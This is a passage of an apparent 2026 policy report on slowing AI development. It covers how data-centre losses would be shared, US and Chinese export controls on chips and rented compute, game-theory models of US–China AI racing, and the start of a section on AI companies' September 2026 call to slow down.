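- **United States:** Suppose a developer owns the site and Meta leases it. Meta keeps paying rent, so its shareholders bear most of the loss. If a young AI company leases it and runs out of cash, the loss passes to whoever guaranteed the lease, and then to the developer and its lenders. These include life insurers and high-yield bond funds. Large American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and the firms that finance them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).
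- **China:** If Alibaba owns the site, its shareholders lose, including many foreigners. If a city's guidance fund built it with a state bank's loan, the city loses its stake and the bank probably extends the loan. Taxpayers then bear the cost over several years, and outsiders may never see it.
- **European Union:** A gigafactory's private owners would share the loss with the EU and national governments, which will have agreed to buy computing time there. How much each pays would depend on the contracts. If Amazon owns the site, Amazon's shareholders lose the money and its European customers lose the service.

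### Could lenders slow AI down?

The same spending also gives a few people power over the pace of development. Four companies account for most of the American building. AI-related borrowers have sold about 31 percent of the safer bonds issued this year by American companies outside finance. Brill, who manages such bonds at the investment firm Invesco, writes that the pace of investment depends partly on whether investors will keep buying these bonds.

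Lenders are already becoming more careful. They want faster repayment, more collateral, and finished buildings. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in October as investors worried about its debts. The Federal Reserve could add to the pressure by assuming larger losses on AI loans in its annual stress tests, which would make banks hold more capital against those loans. But it would have to justify this as protection for the financial system, and the tests don't cover bond funds or private lenders.

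Pressure from lenders is a poor way to slow the most dangerous work, because lenders care about repayment. A company short of money might postpone its next big training run. But it might also raise or save money by releasing a model early, cutting spending on safety research, or replacing staff with AI agents, none of which would make development safer.

Economists disagree about how suddenly funding for AI could stop. Slok (2026) argues that the boom is fairly stable because much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait twenty years for a return, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, is more worried because large technology firms finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets, and the chips may become obsolete before the firms have repaid the debt. Slok's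 example is a data centre with a useful life of twenty years, but that fits the building much better than the servers, which take up most of Google's budget. Patient investors can also keep their existing bonds and still refuse to buy new ones.

If share and bond prices collapsed, AI development would probably slow most in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors, and Oracle and CoreWeave depend on lenders. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would still have large profits from other businesses, but their shareholders would press them to cut back. The effect on training would be delayed because the companies would keep their existing chips. The Federal Reserve compares the current boom to the broadband boom of the late 1990s. When the broadband boom ended, network builders went bankrupt, but others used their cables for years. Chips age much faster than cables, so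 a long slump would eventually reduce the computing power available for frontier models.

A crash would affect Europe through its American suppliers and through the gigafactories, which need private money. Chinese companies would suffer too, since investors would probably sell Alibaba's and Z.ai's shares along with American ones. But the Chinese government could tell state banks to keep lending, and it might see a chance to catch up. The American lead is between three and eight months, so even a year of reduced training in the United States could let Chinese developers close the gap. A crash could therefore slow all three systems for a while, but not equally. There would also be no agreement on what should stop, and spending could resume as soon as investors regained confidence.

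## Export controls: each side trying to slow the other

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy. These export controls are the only slowdown that one government has imposed on another country's AI developers. They mainly affect training, because they limit compute, and they do not restrict American developers. China has responded with controls on minerals that foreign factories need, and in October 2026 it drafted controls on its own AI technology.

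### Why Washington can restrict chips made in Taiwan

No country can make an advanced AI chip alone, and China trails in most of the steps. Even Nvidia relies on TSMC, ASML and South Korean memory makers. American law applies to these foreign companies through the "foreign direct product rule", which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods made abroad if American technology went into making them. In 2020 the department used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

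ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines are probably the hardest part to replace. They fire a laser at tiny drops of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light. A factory can still print small circuits with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but that takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI chips this way.

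The Dutch government decides what ASML may export. In 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration, it held back the licence that ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. Under pressure from Biden's officials, it began requiring licences for the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in 2023 and added two older models in 2024. China provided about 36 percent of ASML's sales that year, so further restrictions put a lot of Dutch revenue at risk. More pressure is likely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the MATCH Act among the coming measures. The bill is meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's.

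China can put pressure on the Netherlands too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November.

### From a ban to licensed sales of the H200

The first rules, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's best chips and the equipment for making similar ones. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits because it had slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek used it to train models. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the limits to the H800. It also began requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the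 chips were going, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still covers overseas subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

The United States has loosened its controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chips worldwide and for some model weights. Four months later Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). They also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again within months. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia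 sell China the much faster H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling advanced chips to China. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse these sales, but it now decides case by case if a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is below the limit. The Grace Blackwell chips on which Mistral trained Large 4 have a TPP of about 40,000 and don't qualify.

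The seller must certify that exports won't delay American orders and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. By default, BIS still refuses to license the same chips for a Chinese company's data centre outside China, so Alibaba could apply to install H200s in Shanghai but would have little hope of a licence to install them in Malaysia.

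Chinese companies have bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" in November (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Chinese officials had also discouraged purchases, and in January customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 was not allowed in. Another likely reason is that Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, at least until November.

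### The November rule on rented computing power

Renting computing power was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to it over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could therefore use thousands of them in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

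The new rule took effect on 19 November. It aims to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. A data centre that was already providing that much has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still let Chinese companies rent large clusters.

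The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s or 300 Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral's 4,000 chips would be about thirteen times that limit. At 16-bit precision and 30 percent of full speed, a cluster at the threshold would need about 200 days to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1, and well over a year for Mistral Large 4. The rule therefore severely restricts large training runs but still allows smaller experiments.

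A company might try to avoid the limit by renting just under it from each of several data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS will count "linked" sites together, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work. Renting from unconnected sites would stay legal, but chips in separate buildings with slow links are much better at answering users' questions than at training one large model. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre switches to Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, which helps companies such as ByteDance.

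Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporters file reports. But Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

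AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, the same chips will keep running, and American developers may get cheaper computing power. The controls mostly move compute from one country to another, so they slow China without necessarily slowing AI development worldwide.

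### How much the controls have slowed China

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Some of the difference would exist even without export controls, because American companies spend much more. But DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

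DeepSeek's delay is one of the better-documented ones. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei chips, at the urging of Chinese officials, and had failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) again lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models, but Z.ai and Moonshot are the clearer recent cases.

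Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule had barely started, so it can't be the main cause of the delay. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, and thought the rule could now push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Moonshot has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, though it made this forecast privately.

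**Distillation**, training a model on a stronger model's answers, also saves a developer compute by reducing trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated and noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

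Anthropic and OpenAI can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which gives them some control over the speed of Chinese development without depending on any government. But a company that sells answers to the public can't easily stop every customer from training on them, and a rival can legally distil any open-weight model whose licence permits it.

Smuggling undermines the chip rules more directly. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Their public evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. A gap is normal when goods travel through a third country, since China records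 where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. But servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

These records show that China is importing expensive servers, but not that every server contains restricted chips. SemiAnalysis bases its larger estimate partly on private sources. Even half a million smuggled chips would be enough for many training runs the size of Mistral's if their owners could assemble them into large clusters, though smugglers would find that harder than selling a few servers at a time.

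The gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence for the controls. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers the period since 2023, when the rules were already in force, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind by Raschka's method. So the controls have not produced a steadily growing American lead, though Chinese models might have caught up without them. Throughout those years, Chinese developers also had rented chips, smuggled chips and answers from American models to learn from, so their progress doesn't show what would happen if the United States cut off all three. The next year should be a better test, since rentals and distillation have both become harder.

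### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the strongest commercial critic of the controls, argued in 2025 that they had failed because they gave Chinese rivals a protected market. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia now have reason to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, which gives the two chipmakers money and experience. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. In December that year, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

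China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before the October 2022 controls. It set up its first "Big Fund" for chips in 2014, and might have kept Nvidia out eventually anyway. Weak demand for Nvidia's H200 supports this view, because Beijing kept discouraging purchases after Washington relaxed its policy. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to cooperate with an existing plan.

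Domestic chips also remain scarce. On paper, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about four-fifths as many operations per second as an H200. But an American export official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggled chips is several times that number. Better software can make up for some of the shortage. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, perform like models with two to three trillion.

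The two effects may arrive at different times. A company that can't buy chips slows down that year, while a new lithography industry takes about a decade to build. For a slowdown in the late 2020s, the evidence favours the view that the controls hold China back. By the mid-2030s, they may have ended US influence over Chinese computing power. This also depends on how fast AI speeds up chip design, which nobody can predict well.

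### Rare earths and China's list of 23 technologies

China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 percent. These metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for some magnets. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked parts.

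On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended American blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced a major expansion of its own export controls. Like the American foreign direct product rule, the new controls covered some foreign-made goods, in this case ones containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

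Rare-earth controls would slow AI only indirectly and after some time, by making it harder for foreign factories to produce equipment. They hurt carmakers sooner. Their main value to Beijing is as a threat that American politicians take seriously.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a list of 23 technologies for export control, including some involving AI models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

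China used a similar list in August 2020, when it added content-recommendation technology to its export controls and gained a say in any sale of TikTok. The new list could give Beijing similar influence if an American company tried to buy a Chinese AI laboratory. With these exemptions, the list would do little to slow American or European developers, who can already download the best Chinese open models. It could slow Chinese companies more. SemiAnalysis expects them to respond to the American rule by training at home and serving customers from data centres abroad. For a closed model, that could require a Chinese licence to send the weights abroad and an American licence to use enough chips.

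China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. On 17 November it warned of countermeasures if Washington acted alone on remote computing, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen but did not resolve the chip disputes.

### Could the controls help a shared slowdown?

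Supporters can argue that the controls give the United States something to offer. Washington could license more chips or allow rentals again if China limited its largest training runs and let inspectors check. The exchange of October 2025 shows that both governments will trade one export control for another. The November 2026 rule may be easier to trade than earlier ones, because it was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose head, Bessent, also leads trade talks with China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", the Bureau of Industry and Security.

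The controls also produce records that inspectors could use as a starting point for a treaty that counted chips. H200 exporters have to list their customers' remote users in China, and laboratories test the chips before they leave. Data centres abroad must find out who ultimately owns the companies that rent from them. But these records leave out smuggled chips and the chips Huawei makes in China. The more China relies on its own factories, the less of its compute American export records cover.

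The opposing argument is that four years of controls have led Beijing to see any proposed slowdown as containment. American officials have given it good reason to. BIS justified even the H200 rule, which loosened the controls, by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the same government proposed a joint cap on training, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the cap was meant to preserve that lead.

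An equal cap might suit China better than it seems. If neither country could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies would have to give up training runs they can already carry out, while most Chinese companies would lose little. The US government would then face the opposite complaint at home, that it had given up its advantage in chips. An agreement might therefore need to set its first cap above what either side can train today, or loosen the export controls in stages as inspections proved reliable.

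Washington's possible concessions are also less valuable than they appear. China has shown little interest in the H200, and the next president could end Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Beijing would probably value lithography machines more, since they would let China make its own chips for years, but American officials would be least willing to release them for the same reason. The Dutch government would also have to agree.

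## Why each side hesitates to slow down alone

A government that stops while its rival carries on loses ground. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this prospect should deter a government from slowing down. That depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the race is and whether it expects the other to stop too.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

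Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI scores 10, and the loser scores −10. If the winner fails to control its AI, both score −90. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The setup follows the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but the numbers are only illustrative.

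Say both governments put the chance of losing control at 5 percent. A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and the country that paused can expect −14. If both race, the possible win and the possible loss cancel out, which leaves −4.5 each. The American score comes first in each cell:

| 5 percent risk | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
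| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get −4.5, although each would get 0 if both slowed down.

Now suppose both governments think the risk is 20 percent:

| 20 percent risk | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

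Racing against a paused rival now brings −10, so neither country wants to break a shared pause. But if one country races, the other still does better by racing too. Pausing together and racing together are therefore both stable, and both countries prefer the pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

The only change is the belief that racing may destroy the winner too. With these scores, the switch comes when the risk of losing control reaches 10 percent, because losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, the switch would come at 1 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

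Neither government has good reason to slow down unless both are worried enough. If the United States puts the risk at 20 percent and China puts it at 5 percent, China will race, and the best American response is to race too. Even if both put it at 20 percent, the United States should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that China will pause. At 12 percent, it would need to be about 81 percent sure. Verification therefore matters most when governments are only slightly more worried than they must be for pausing to make sense.

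*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, reaches a similar condition without assuming that anyone can stop. In its model, one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most work, and each country chooses only whether to hurry. Finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and hurrying adds a cost c for both. If x is the chance that a careful country beats a hurried one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, it is a prisoner's dilemma whenever c is below 18.

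They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The threat of racing later can then keep both careful, if they earn more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both hurry. This threat works best while AGI seems far off, so an agreement would be weakest just before AGI arrives, when it mattered most. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds dangers that build up over time and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

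*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a country less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, so this result follows largely from how the paper defines security. The formula may still describe how many officials think, since defeat by a rival feels more immediate than losing control of a machine.

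### A third country that can host the work

Suppose both countries believe in the 20 percent risk and agree to pause. A third country, which has data centres but no leading developer, offers to host companies that want to continue. The work goes more slowly there, so suppose it carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The host has an expected loss of 4.5 from that risk but gains 6 in rent, taxes and jobs, so it accepts. The United States and China each have the same expected loss but gain nothing.

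Beijing and Washington would both still rather pause than restart the race. But the pause is now worth less, so each needs to be more confident that the other will pause, about 59 percent instead of 44 if the host's work adds no further risk once a large country is racing. That confidence is also harder to gain, because each will wonder whether the other's companies are behind the work abroad.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that developers will move to places with little oversight, but is sceptical of such warnings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends that countries adopt similar rules for cloud companies so that developers gain less by moving. Developers could move to Malaysia, or to the EU once its gigafactories open. The United States could make it harder for other countries to host them by refusing export licences for the chips.

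### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, created the best-known model of that choice. It has these variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without a disaster.
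- **c − s** is the team's score. The highest score wins, so precautions cost speed.
- **μ** (mu) shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions.
- **e** is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 know each other's strength, then at full enmity the weaker team loses nothing by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 0.5. The stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

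At half enmity, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.6 without losing the race, which lowers the risk to 40 percent. The weaker team could win only by setting its own safety level below 0.3, and a 30 percent chance of success is worth no more to it than letting its rival win (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A wider lead is therefore safer, which gives some support to export controls. But the controls could also increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity grew from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 40 to 60 percent.

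Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. If capability matters much more and each team knows only its own strength, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely win a crowded race. Enmity is easier to change than the technology. For example, companies could promise in advance to share any enormous profits, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies with the same model.

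The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that has just learned that a rival is close has more reason to take risks.

### What later models change

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, a race can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can last, although both firms would earn more by pacing.

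In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to keep racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing too. That small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down first. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But in their version of pacing, the leader waits while the other firm catches up, and American politicians who want to keep their country's lead would find that hard to accept.

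Their model also reverses the older finding about information. If firms can hide new AI models before release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This result is probably more relevant to a slowdown agreement than the older one, because governments could keep watching each other and respond to what they saw.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of a common limit on the share of compute that three racing companies spend on research. Without the limit, the companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With it, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Only someone who already thinks the race is extremely dangerous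 would expect a benefit this large, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. A company that holds back alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how states choose between racing and pausing, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that the technology will work, the paper's formulas imply that a state will join a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while the other races, it must think catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

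A state with a 73 percent chance of winning will join a mutual pause at a ratio of only 0.4, but its rival needs a ratio of 2.8. So the country that is behind, currently China, may be harder to persuade. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and that their general attitude to risk mattered less. But people playing a short game have much less at stake than a government does.

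### Is China racing?

These models assume that both countries are trying to get there first. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thinks China is. Roussel and colleagues recount that he cited the roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced. Liang Wenfeng has also said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese laboratory can get within months of the frontier.

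Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, concluded in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his finding that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources supports the view that it was. China's AI Plus plan, for instance, sets targets for how widely people use AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

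Alibaba's $53 billion is weaker evidence of a race than it sounds, because it roughly equals the company's existing three-year budget for cloud computing and AI, which also pays for serving ordinary customers. The Chinese government also discourages its best laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 and lets them publish their weights, which a government racing to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

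The public evidence fits a country where several companies are racing and the government mainly wants AI in use. But Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before Kimi K3, and a secret state programme wouldn't show up in speeches or budgets. The government could also change its mind if it came to believe the United States was about to win.

### What a lead of months is worth

The case for racing also depends on what the winner gets. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". His reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as would previously have taken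 thirty months.

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), that progress would give one country lasting power over another only if two more things were true. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding and disabling a rival's missiles before the rival could launch them. If governments expect a rival to gain this power, they have a reason to attack its data centres first. Developers are also most likely to lose control of the AI during a sudden jump.

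Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival can close the gap by stealing a model's weights or by training its own model on that model's answers. They also cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI advances will turn quickly into military dominance, because an army still needs large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories take time to build.

At today's speed of research, a lead of three to eight months probably wouldn't give either country lasting power. It might if research sped up tenfold. Nobody can be confident of that in advance, but governments may act on the fear of it.

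### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such talk can be self-fulfilling, because China may conclude that it must race to avoid being dominated. In the second payoff table, for example, China's best choice changes from pausing to racing if its estimate of the chance that the United States will pause falls from 50 to 40 percent, even though nobody has built anything new.

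Companies that want fewer rules also benefit from talk of a race with China. OpenAI has argued that restricting training on copyrighted material would hurt the United States in that race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls it largely a myth that Chinese AI is a lightly regulated "wild west". China's filing system supports that claim for public chatbots, but much less for training.

The competition also has causes other than rhetoric. Companies would still want to beat each other if no politician ever mentioned a race, and China was trying to make its own chips years before the current rhetoric. A government that changed its language would still need to convince the other that it had changed its plans.

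Opponents of a unilateral US slowdown argue that it would give the lead to an authoritarian state. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Pethokoukis wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentator Hunter Ash adds that there is no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, because if the other side secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, a country that paused has lost and can't respond by starting its own project.

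Katzke and Futerman answer that winning the race could endanger democracy too, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain enormous power at home. This risk is a good reason to want both countries to stop, but it doesn't make an authoritarian victory any more acceptable to Americans.

The opponents are largely right about a long, unconditional pause. In both payoff tables, a country that pauses while its rival races does worse than if it had raced, and in Roussel and colleagues' model only a state with an extreme fear of catastrophe would accept that outcome. A delay of a few weeks, like those some American companies accepted in 2026, is different because it uses up only part of the American lead. An offer to stop only if China stops and lets inspectors check is also different. To reject that offer, opponents have to show that the danger is too small to justify stopping or,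 as Aschenbrenner and Ash both argue, that cheating would be too easy.

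## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down, and how three governments answered

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI development should slow down. By the following Wednesday, President Trump had dismissed the idea, the Chinese foreign ministry had complained of "fearmongering", and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had endorsed a slowdown. The companies later delayed some of their own work, though probably not by enough to change much.

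The July break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

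### What Amodei asked for

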